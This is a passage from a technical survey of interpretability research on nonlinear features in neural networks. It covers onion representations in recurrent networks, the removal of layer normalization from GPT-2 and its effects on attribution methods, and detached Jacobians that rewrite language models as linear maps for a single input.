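*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers on spirals, which combine a circle with a line, when adding two-digit numbers. A simple spiral would store the number a as (a/100, cos 36°a, sin 36°a). The first coordinate gives the number's size, and a probe can read it along one direction. The other two give the last digit, so 17 and 27 share a point on the circle, while 17 and 18 are 36° apart. Like the circle, the spiral challenges the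 idea that features are one-dimensional, and it also lies in a small linear subspace.

### Position stored as magnitude

A clearer violation of linearity comes from recurrent networks, which store all information about earlier inputs in one hidden vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens, chosen from 30, and then repeat them. Even the smallest network, whose hidden vector had 48 numbers, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

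The researchers tested three accounts of how the hidden vector stores the tokens. For each, they learned an edit that should replace chosen tokens and measured how often the network then produced the edited sequence:

| Account | 48 hidden numbers | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
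| One vector per token, scaled according to position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the third account works for the two smallest sizes. Suppose "red" has the vector (1, 0), "blue" has (0, 1), and the network adds the second token's vector at a tenth of the first's strength. The sequence red–blue is then (1, 0.1), and blue–red is (0.1, 1). To repeat red–blue, the network outputs the token with the largest component, red, subtracts its contribution and finds blue in what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the layers in order.

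Here scale doesn't mean intensity. Making the second token's contribution ten times larger does not make it a stronger second token but turns it into a first token. Additivity survives, because the hidden vector is still a sum of contributions and the successful edit simply adds a vector that depends on the position and on the old and new tokens. What fails is the rule that a direction identifies a feature, since "red in first place" and "red in second place" share a direction. (In the trained networks they share it only roughly, because each hidden number has its own scale.)

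Linear probes that had to output the whole sequence at once could not decode sequences from the 64-number networks, and neither could probes with a hidden layer. A probe that removed each token before reading the next was almost perfect. An onion needs only 30 directions to store 30 tokens in nine positions, whereas using a separate direction for each token in each position would take 270.

This refutes the strong form for small recurrent networks. The larger networks stored each position in its own subspace, although the edit for onions also worked on them. A network can read an onion's contents only in order, which suits repeating a list but few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since they too must fit many features into a small space, but did not test this. Normalization would not rule it out, because dividing (1, 0.1) by any number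 keeps the first component ten times as large as the second.

### Tangent spaces

Olah's scaling condition also has a geometric form that researchers can test without first knowing the features. The activations a network produces at a layer form its activation manifold, which is usually much smaller than the whole space. The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which a small step stays on the manifold. If a feature is a ray from the origin, strengthening it slightly keeps the activation on the ray, so the activation lies in its own tangent space. On the unit circle, by contrast, the tangent at (1, 0) is the direction (0, 1), and the activation has no component along it.

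Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use this to split activations in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. Projecting an activation onto the tangent space keeps the part made of rays and leaves the curved part in the remainder. They checked the method on a small network they had trained both to add modulo 53 and to reconstruct eight sparse numbers. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still reconstruct the numbers, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved addition and ruined the reconstruction.

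The test measures scaling, regardless of how many dimensions a feature has. If a circle's radius also varied freely, the outward direction would belong to the tangent space and the whole feature would count as linear, as Olah's definition requires. Mackey and colleagues describe the split as approximate because it depends on where the origin is and works best for near-perfect circles.

In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content appeared in the tangent part, with exceptions in tasks known to involve curved features. The tool used to measure this content translates activations into words through an average Jacobian. Because the tool is itself a linear map, it may miss information that a model stores in curved form.

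Curvature also matters for interventions. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the circle's centre as the days are. Mackey and colleagues cite Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), who found that moving activations along the manifold changed a model's choices smoothly, while moving them off it could destroy the model's fluency.

### If any nonlinear map is allowed

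Linear probes missed the onion, but allowing nonlinear probes without limit creates another problem, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher transforms the network's activation with a reversible map and assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the result. The algorithm passes if changing a part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output. Csordás and colleagues point out that the theory allows any reversible map, though in practice researchers nearly always use linear ones.

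Sutter and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm can match any network if the maps can be arbitrary. If every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation, calculate the algorithm's variables itself and present them as parts of the activation. To change a variable, it switches to an activation that produces the required output. Such a map could translate the circles of a modular addition network into the running total of an algorithm that adds by counting up one at a time, so the algorithm would pass the test even though the network never counts. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a task that the models could not do.

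A linear map can't do this, since it can't even compute XOR. Assuming linearity therefore restricts which explanations are allowed, as well as making a claim about networks. This restriction hides nonlinear features, but removing it makes the test meaningless, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

The onion experiment suggests a practical compromise of allowing a nonlinear map but restricting it to a narrow, prescribed form. Its edits used one vector per token and a simple formula for how the scale of each hidden number changes with position. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that control this change instead of learning them, accuracy for the 64-number network dropped from 87% to 21%. If the map had been flexible enough to fit anything, restricting its form would not have reduced accuracy so much.

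### Naming the model, layer, feature and data

Whether the Othello model represented the board linearly depended on the feature being tested. Linearity can also depend on the data. Lee and colleagues give the example of GloVe, an early set of word embeddings. Vector arithmetic on these embeddings solved 75% of one set of analogies but under 30% of a larger set. The layer matters too. The main theoretical arguments for linear features apply only to the final layer, but researchers usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Many studies still rely on the hypothesis without testing it. The survey lists 11 papers with supporting examples, six with counterexamples and nearly 40 that assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

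Lee and colleagues turn their demand for a named model, layer, feature and dataset into a formula, which adds a measure of error and a tolerance ε. A feature y(x) of the input x is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

E[error(W a(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where a(x) is the activation and E is the average over the inputs. This is a claim about readout. A claim about use also needs an intervention that changes the model's output as a change in the feature should.

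For the Othello model, ownership passes the first test at a tolerance of 1% in the later layers, but colour fails. Colour also passes at a tolerance of 30%, though always guessing the most common state is wrong only 38% of the time. The tolerance therefore matters as much as the other choices. The one-layer Othello model passes the readout test but fails the use test.

Under this definition, whether the circles count as linear also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues list them as counterexamples to the strong form, but they allow y(x) to be a vector. The weekday is linearly represented if the feature is the pair of coordinates on the circle, because an affine map can read them, but not if the feature is a number from 0 to 6. The definition also doesn't require the length of a feature's vector to represent intensity, which Olah regards as part of linearity, so passing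 both tests doesn't establish what happens when that length doubles.

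## Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

Layer normalization rescales a transformer's residual stream to a standard size, so doubling the whole stream barely changes what the next block receives. It also breaks additivity, so one component's contribution to the output depends on everything else in the stream. The smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, contains 25 of these normalization steps. Researchers have since replaced them all with affine maps, so a working language model can be compared with and without this type of nonlinearity.

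### Scaling, sums and gradients

The two common versions of normalization are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r.

Here μ is the mean of the components of x, σ = √(variance + ε), r = √(mean square + ε), ε is a small constant, and γ and β are learned vectors. The next matrix can absorb γ and β, and Guo and colleagues show how earlier layers can absorb the subtraction of the mean, which leaves only the division, a nonlinear step. If each column of a weight matrix has its mean subtracted, the components of the matrix's output average to zero. If the components of every vector added to the residual stream average to zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output.

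Apart from γ, ε and a constant factor, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length:

| Input | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −4) | 4 | (0, −1) |
| (3, 4) + (0, −4) = (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) |

The first two rows show homogeneity of degree 0 for positive factors. The constant ε makes this slightly inexact, which matters only for activations close to zero. Additivity fails because the outputs for (3, 4) and (0, −4) add up to (0.6, −0.2), but the output for the sum of the inputs, (3, 0), is (1, 0). Adding (0, −4) raised the first output from 0.6 to 1, although its first component is zero, because it shortened the vector.

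For a function of degree 0, Euler's theorem becomes J(x)x = 0, so the Jacobian at x maps x to zero. At (3, 4), for example, the Jacobian has rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072), and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0). In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove that, as a result, the gradient of any loss with respect to the vector entering the final normalization is perpendicular to that vector.

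This causes trouble for methods that estimate a component's effect by multiplying it by a gradient. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the stream, another writes (0, 4), and the analyst wants to explain the first output, 0.6:

| Method | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component and recompute | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times component | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Hold the length at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

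The gradient estimates cancel, as they always do when the components add up to the whole stream. *RelP* (2025) introduces an attribution method that avoids this "relevance collapse" by treating the scale as a constant when computing gradients. The contributions then add up to the output, but the method doesn't account for how the second component suppresses the first output by lengthening the vector.

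### One step at a time

If the scale were the same for every input, all three rows of the table would agree. Heimersheim (2024, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*) thought a constant scale might work because earlier measurements had found that σ varies little between tokens. The exceptions are the first token of a text and the marker that separates documents, where σ is much larger.

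Replacing every σ by its average at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond repair. The loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, either overflowed or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give about 10.8. Heimersheim therefore replaced one σ at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but then recovered.

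The order of removal mattered. Heimersheim began with the normalization before the MLP blocks, then moved to the attention blocks and the final normalization. Within attention, he changed the inputs to the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, before the inputs to the values, which carry the content, because the values were more sensitive. He gave first tokens and document markers their own constants and removed these special cases at the end. The process took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one GPU.

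The best model without layer normalization had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the web pages used for fine-tuning. A control model that received the same training but kept its normalization had a loss of 2.966. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 without normalization and 2.850 with it. A difference of 0.05 means the model without normalization gives the correct token about 5% less probability on average. Heimersheim estimates that having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million would reduce performance by a similar amount.

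Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On the two larger models the original procedure failed because gradients exploded. The researchers made two changes. They updated each average during training until the moment they froze it, and they added a penalty for differences in σ between token positions. In the table, each cell gives the loss of the control model, then the loss without normalization:

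| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 → 3.080 | 2.851 → 2.885 | 2.811 → 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 → 2.764 | 2.575 → 2.658 | 2.572 → 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 → 2.638 | 2.623 → 2.750 | 2.507 → 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 → 2.505 | 2.467 → 130.220 | 2.382 → 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, all four models without normalization had lower losses than the original GPT-2 models, but only because they had trained further on that kind of text. Their losses were 0.01 to 0.13 higher than those of the controls, and longer fine-tuning did not close this gap. The one exception was GPT-2 XL without normalization, whose loss on The Pile rose to 130.

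GPT-2 XL's loss of 130 was caused by three of the 10,000 test sequences. Its median loss on The Pile was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. In those three sequences, a line break preceded a character such as a tab or a form feed (an old page-break code), and the model had not seen these combinations during fine-tuning. The loss rose above 50 at that character and kept growing over the following text, reaching 5 million for a single token.

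A loss that large requires some wrong token's logit to exceed the correct one's by about 5 million. A model with a final normalization could not produce such a gap, because normalization limits the length of the vector entering the unembedding, which in turn limits the logits. The failure disappears on the filtered version of The Pile, which leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

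### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into contributions from the components that wrote to the residual stream. It multiplies each component's output c by the unembedding matrix, using the scale that the final normalization had on the original input. The quantity that it approximates, the direct effect, is the change in the logits when the analyst subtracts c from the final stream r and recomputes the normalization:

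LN(r)W_U − LN(r − c)W_U.

These are the third and first rows of the earlier table of methods. Both leave out any effect that c has through later blocks.

Baroni and colleagues compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect in the original model and 58% in the control. Without normalization it was necessarily 0%, because the map from the final stream to the logits is then affine. The 49% is the informative figure because it shows how far off a common approximation can be in an ordinary model. The exact attributions describe only the altered model, whose heads may contribute differently from those of the original GPT-2.

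### Attribution patching

To find out which parts of a model matter for a task, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure the change in the output. This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in activation, δ, by the gradient of the output measure M:

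M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

Normalization was an obvious possible source of error in this estimate, because the gradient doesn't capture any change along the stream's own direction. Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, had called normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity".

Baroni and colleagues tested the suspicion on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to perform badly. Removing normalization did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement in error across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were if anything slightly worse. In a post also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they conclude that the softmax in attention and the MLPs must be the main limits on attribution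 patching. They tested only one task and one model size, and did not measure how much the softmax and the MLPs each contribute.

Later work on newer models is consistent with this conclusion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a second-order term plus a remainder:

½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. For M(a) = a², moving a from 1 to 3 changes M by 8. The gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, and the second-order term supplies the missing 4. For a deep network, H depends on everything between the patched component and the output.

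Zhang and Wang found that this full-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Correcting it with the full-network curvature worked much better and takes one extra backward pass through the model. When they divided δ into five steps and corrected each one, the error on Llama 3.1 8B fell by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang list normalization among the parts of the downstream path that are nearly linear in normal operation, which would explain why removing it changed so little.

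### Neurons that work through the scale

The third test concerned confidence neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues had described in 2024. These neurons depend on the failure of additivity. Each is in the last MLP block and adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The vector hardly affects any logit directly, but it increases the stream's norm, so the final normalization shrinks everything else in the stream.

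Suppose the final stream is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding uses only the first two coordinates, multiplying each by 10. Dividing the stream by its length, 5, gives logits of 6 and 8, and softmax then gives the second token a probability of 88%. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the length becomes 13 and the logits become 2.3 and 3.1. The second token is still more likely, but its probability drops to 68%. Direct logit attribution would give this neuron a contribution of zero despite that drop.

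Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, in the control and in the version without normalization. Fixing all three at their average values reduced the entropy of the original model's predictions (a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens) by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the version without normalization, neither changed, because the neurons still produced their vectors but no later step made the model's confidence depend on vector length.

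That version of GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.034. But these figures compare it with the original model, so they also include the effect of fine-tuning. For GPT-2 XL the researchers report the control too, and there the pattern is weaker:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
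|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with normalization | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without normalization | 2.381 | 0.025 |

GPT-2 XL became more confident after fine-tuning alone than after fine-tuning with layer normalization removed, although the removal made its confidence slightly less accurate. According to the post, confidence neurons matter much less in larger models.

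Losing these neurons does not fully explain why removing layer normalization increases the loss. When the researchers disabled the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the version without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

### What the removal says about the original model

In 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says that it is not essential for comparable performance "in these models". The later wording is better supported, because the experiments show only that a GPT-2 model can learn to work without normalization. The original model may still use it, as its confidence neurons do.

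Fine-tuning also changed the length of the first token's vector. In the original GPT-2 Medium, this length grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the version without normalization, it stays between about 300 and 500, like the lengths of other tokens' vectors. The penalty on differences in σ encourages this, but the same change appeared in runs without the penalty. A constant scale therefore works partly because fine-tuning made the true scale vary less.

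The large first-token vector is thought to support attention sinks, in which heads put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention there fell from 55% to 45%, a much smaller change than the change in the vector's length, so the model seems to have other ways of producing sinks.

Heimersheim took the small rise in loss as evidence that researchers who treat the scale as constant in ordinary models probably don't miss important behaviour. The later tests only partly support this. Attribution patching was no less accurate with normalization than without it, but direct logit attribution was off by about half and cannot detect a confidence neuron.

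The final normalization seems to have a separate role during training. Kanavalau and colleagues show that without it, once the correct token has the highest logit, the model can always reduce its loss by lengthening the final vector. With a final normalization, lengthening the vector has no effect. Without normalization, if the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only alternative has a logit of 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits reduces it to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. This pressure towards larger logits might contribute to overconfidence, but the cause is still uncertain.

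When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization from small models without replacing it, the logits grew rapidly. A penalty that kept the vector's length near a fixed target largely prevented this. With the same penalty, they removed all normalization from GPT-2 XL and obtained a loss of 2.650 on The Pile, compared with 2.530 when they kept only the final normalization. Removing normalization therefore doesn't inevitably cause the extreme failure on three sequences.

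### Newer architectures

According to Raschka's *RMSNorm*, most current language models, including the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. This should not hinder removal, since the nonlinear division is the same. However, newer models are also much larger than GPT-2 and use different MLPs and position encodings.

Kanavalau and colleagues tested some of these features together, in models with RMSNorm, SwiGLU and a newer position encoding that they trained from scratch on children's stories. Instead of switching off one step at a time, they blended each normalization with a fixed scaling,

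g · RMSNorm(x) + (1 − g) · c x,

leaving out the learned gains. They lowered g gradually from 1 to 0 in all the chosen steps together, after which the next matrix could absorb the scaling. Removing every step except the last raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing them all raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. The larger models in the study lost less, but the largest had only 30 million parameters. In that model, removing the internal steps also made text generation up to 18% faster.

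Removing normalization has also helped with formal verification. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size with piecewise-linear replacements for softmax and GELU, then removed all 25 normalization steps. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the removal included 5,000 training steps that the comparison model did not receive, so the true increase may be larger. Without the final normalization, the difference between two logits is an affine function of the final vector, so Somani could calculate exactly how large a disturbance would change the model's choice. For a small circuit that chooses between single and double closing quotes, he proved that no change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate alters the choice on any of 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to a circuit that he had modified further, including by replacing an attention head with a short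 program.

*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced a different kind of replacement, Dynamic Tanh, which applies tanh(αx) to each coordinate separately. Models can train well with it, but tanh is also nonlinear, so this method replaces one nonlinearity with another.

Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia, a later family of open models, but wrote in their post that they ran out of time to finish the work. Their conference slides from April 2026 still list as open questions whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, what causes overconfidence, and what causes instability during removal. Kanavalau and colleagues write that they have not tested the unusually large activations that occur in modern language models. A constant scale is most likely to fail on these activations because it passes them on at full size instead of shrinking them as normalization would.

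## Language models rewritten as a linear system for one input

Freezing a language model's normalization scales, attention weights and other input-dependent factors at their values for one input gives a linear map that reproduces the model's output for that input exactly. This requires no training, whereas removing normalization from GPT-2 required retraining it. It is less clear what the map explains, because many different linear maps can reproduce a single output.

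### The linear part of attention

An attention head's output for token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector of token j, W_V and W_O are learned matrices, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. With constant weights, this would be linear in the token vectors. But the weights are a softmax of the scores xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ, so the same vectors determine both what the head carries and where it carries it from.

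If an attention head gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0, softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling all the token vectors doubles both vectors in each score's dot product, so the scores quadruple to 4 and 0 and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. If the tokens carry the values 10 and 20, which also double, the head's output rises from 12.7 to 20.4, whereas a linear map would give 25.4. In a transformer, the normalization before the head cancels a doubling of the whole vector, but a change along only some directions can still shift the weights.

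Additivity fails because attention multiplies each token's value by a weight, and both depend on the input. Suppose the two tokens have values of 0 and attention scores of 1 and 0. Raising the first token's value to 10 adds 7.3 to the output. Raising its score to 4 instead adds nothing, because both values are still 0. Making both changes adds 9.8, which is 2.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction term would be 0 if the weights were frozen at 0.73 and 0.27.

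### Splitting attention-only models into paths

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced freezing as a thought experiment and applied it to small transformers that have attention but no MLPs, ignoring normalization. A researcher runs the model twice, recording every head's attention pattern in the first run and reusing those patterns in the second. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

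Without any layers, such a model multiplies a token by the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U. It can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds a term for each head h:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) tⱼ,

where tⱼ is a vector that identifies token j. The matrix in brackets gives the effect of attending to any token on the logit of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries. A second matrix of the same size, W_EᵀW_QᵀW_K W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens.

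These matrices depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input, and only the attention pattern changes. They can therefore reveal errors before anyone sees them in the model's output. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because attention depends on the pairs "keep"–"in" and "keep"–"at", while the effect on the next word depends only on "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their trained models. They also found that most heads in one-layer models use much of their capacity to copy earlier tokens. In one model, the eigenvalues of the matrices suggested that 10 of the 12 heads did so.

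In a two-layer model, each path from input to output either goes through one head in a layer or skips that layer. If each layer has 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two. A path through two heads acts like an extra head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. If the later head gives a token a weight of 0.5, and the earlier head moves information to that token with a weight of 0.8, the path has a weight of 0.4.

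These combined heads mattered little in the small two-layer models. First-layer heads had a more important effect on the queries and keys of second-layer heads, which changed where those heads attended. This makes possible induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. With the attention patterns frozen, the linear system still describes the copying but takes the result of the search as given. Elhage and colleagues therefore expanded the attention scores into paths as well, which they could do because the scores are bilinear before the softmax. They call the absence of MLPs a major weakness of the work.

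### Freezing a complete language model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended freezing to complete models, including MLPs and normalization. The method uses the fact that each nonlinear step in many current models is the product of an input-dependent factor and something linear in the input. For an input x*, it holds the following factors constant:

| Step | Original | With one factor frozen |
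|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x / r(x) | x / r(x*) |
| Attention | A(x) W_V x | A(x*) W_V x |
| Swish activation | t · sigmoid(t) | t · sigmoid(t*) |
| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) ⊙ Zx | Swish(Wx*) ⊙ Zx |

Here r is the normalization scale, and W and Z are the two input matrices of a SwiGLU layer. GELU, which Gemma 3 uses, also contains a factor of t, so the method treats it like Swish.

The last step is to calculate the Jacobian of the output with respect to each token's embedding. The software runs the model as usual but "detaches" the frozen factors, which means that it treats them as constants when it calculates derivatives. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian, J⁺. Because the models' linear layers have no biases, the frozen model is linear and not just affine, so the output is

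y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ(x*) x*ᵢ,

with one matrix for each input token. Bias-free ReLU networks, such as the image denoisers described earlier, satisfy the same kind of formula without any freezing.

Golden tested the formula on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in float32 and 10⁻³ in float16. The journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks at higher precision, as rounding error does, so the formula itself is exact.

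Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not come close to the output. One reason is normalization, whose own Jacobian maps its input to zero, as the previous section showed. Swish causes a further mismatch because it is not homogeneous. Swish(1) is 0.731, but Swish(2) is 1.762 instead of 1.462. Only the frozen version, 0.731t, obeys the scaling rule. At t = 1 the two slopes give different results:

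| | Slope | Slope × input | Change from t = 1 to 1.1 | Change from t = 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 0.928 | 0.928 | +0.093 | −0.928 |
| Frozen sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.731 | +0.073 | −0.731 |
| True value | | 0.731 | +0.094 | −0.731 |

The frozen slope is the slope of the line from the origin to (1, 0.731). It correctly gives the output and the effect of deleting the input, but not the effect of small changes to the input. It can even have the wrong sign. At t = −2, the frozen slope is 0.119, while the true slope is −0.091.

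### Why an exact match is weak evidence

Any function has a matrix that reproduces its output at a single input. If x is not zero, let

A(x) = f(x)xᵀ / ‖x‖².

For any function f and nonzero input x, the matrix A(x) = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² satisfies A(x)x = f(x), because xᵀx = ‖x‖². Suppose a program returns 10 for the input (3, 4). The formula gives the matrix (1.2, 1.6), and 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. This works whether the program is a neural network, a lookup table or a random number generator. The matrices (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) also give 10, but they attribute the output to the two entries of the input in different proportions.

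More generally, adding any matrix that maps x to zero leaves the output unchanged. Llama 3.2 3B uses vectors of 3,072 numbers, so the detached Jacobian for eight tokens has about 75 million entries, but reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations on them. Golden's method also reproduces the output of every layer, but at each layer many other matrices would give the same output for this input.

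The case for the detached Jacobian must therefore rest on how Golden constructs it. Unlike the formula above, it uses the model's own weights and follows the model's own steps. However, the construction involves choices that the model does not settle. A SwiGLU layer multiplies three input-dependent factors, Wx, sigmoid(Wx) and Zx, and any one of them could stay variable while the others are frozen. Take a single unit that computes Swish(x₁) · x₂ at the input (2, 3), where its output is 5.28:

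| What stays constant | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Swish(x₁), as in Golden's method | 0 | 5.28 |
| sigmoid(x₁) and x₂ | 5.28 | 0 |
| sigmoid(x₁), with each remaining gradient halved | 2.64 | 2.64 |

Each of the three rows adds up to the correct output. The last row follows the rules of *RelP*, the attribution method that also freezes normalization scales. Setting either input to zero would remove the whole output, and no split of 5.28 into two contributions can show this.

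This choice affects which words an explanation credits. If a word affects the output by opening a gate or attracting attention, Golden's matrices include that effect in their constants, so the word gets no credit for it. *DePass* (2025) makes a similar choice when it freezes attention scores and MLP activations to split each hidden state into additive parts. It describes this as eliminating "second-order effects", which is accurate for the frozen model, but the original model still has them. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead passes credit back through an attention head's queries and keys as well as its values.

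Researchers have sometimes chosen freezing rules by their results. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* applies RelP's rules to a tool that reads activations through a Jacobian averaged over many prompts. A related collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, provides ordinary and frozen versions for eight models, with identical outputs but different gradients. Three of the models use a router to send each token to a few of many MLPs. For two of these, researchers compared several sets of rules and kept the one that gave the best readings. That set included multiplying the gradient through one of the MLPs by four. Choosing rules this way is reasonable for tuning a tool, but the researchers did not use exactness as a criterion.

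The detached Jacobian also does not apply to nearby inputs. Golden writes that it will be "extremely different" a short distance away. The journal version calls the models "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate than "locally linear" in the earlier title. A bias-free ReLU network has the same matrix throughout a region, but a transformer's frozen factors change continuously with the input, so in general its matrix holds only at the one input.

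Golden argues that this matters less for language models because text consists of separate tokens, so there is no obvious need to study the vectors between them. This is a fair reply about tiny changes to an embedding, but people who want to explain a prediction usually also want to know how a different word would change it. Replacing "bridge" with "road" in a prompt changes the attention weights, gates and scales, so the analyst has to run the model again and calculate new matrices.

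Ordinary Jacobians describe small changes correctly, but a model's behaviour on real text does not fully determine them either. Suppose a function returns x₁, and x₂ is zero in all the data. Adding 100x₂ to the function changes none of its outputs on the data but changes its Jacobian from (1, 0) to (1, 100). Mackey and colleagues prove a similar result for the averaged Jacobian, under mild technical conditions. They also trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the averaged Jacobian's readings without changing the model's outputs. In their experiments, the readings became much worse when they removed the directions that real activations do not follow, so the readings depend on the part of the Jacobian that the data do not determine.

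### Low rank and steering

Golden found that the detached Jacobians have very low rank. He measured their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

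The leading singular vectors also resembled words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The main output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions from early layers were unintelligible. Words about bridges and roads appeared by layer 25, and the predicted word, "only", became prominent later.

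Some of this would be true of any function f. The matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to f(x) and has a stable rank of exactly 1, with the output as its only output direction and the input as its only input direction. So it is not surprising in itself that the strongest directions correspond to the predicted word and the words of the prompt. The weaker directions and the changes from layer to layer are more informative. Golden did not design the detached Jacobian to have low rank, so its low rank reflects something about the model and the chosen factors together.

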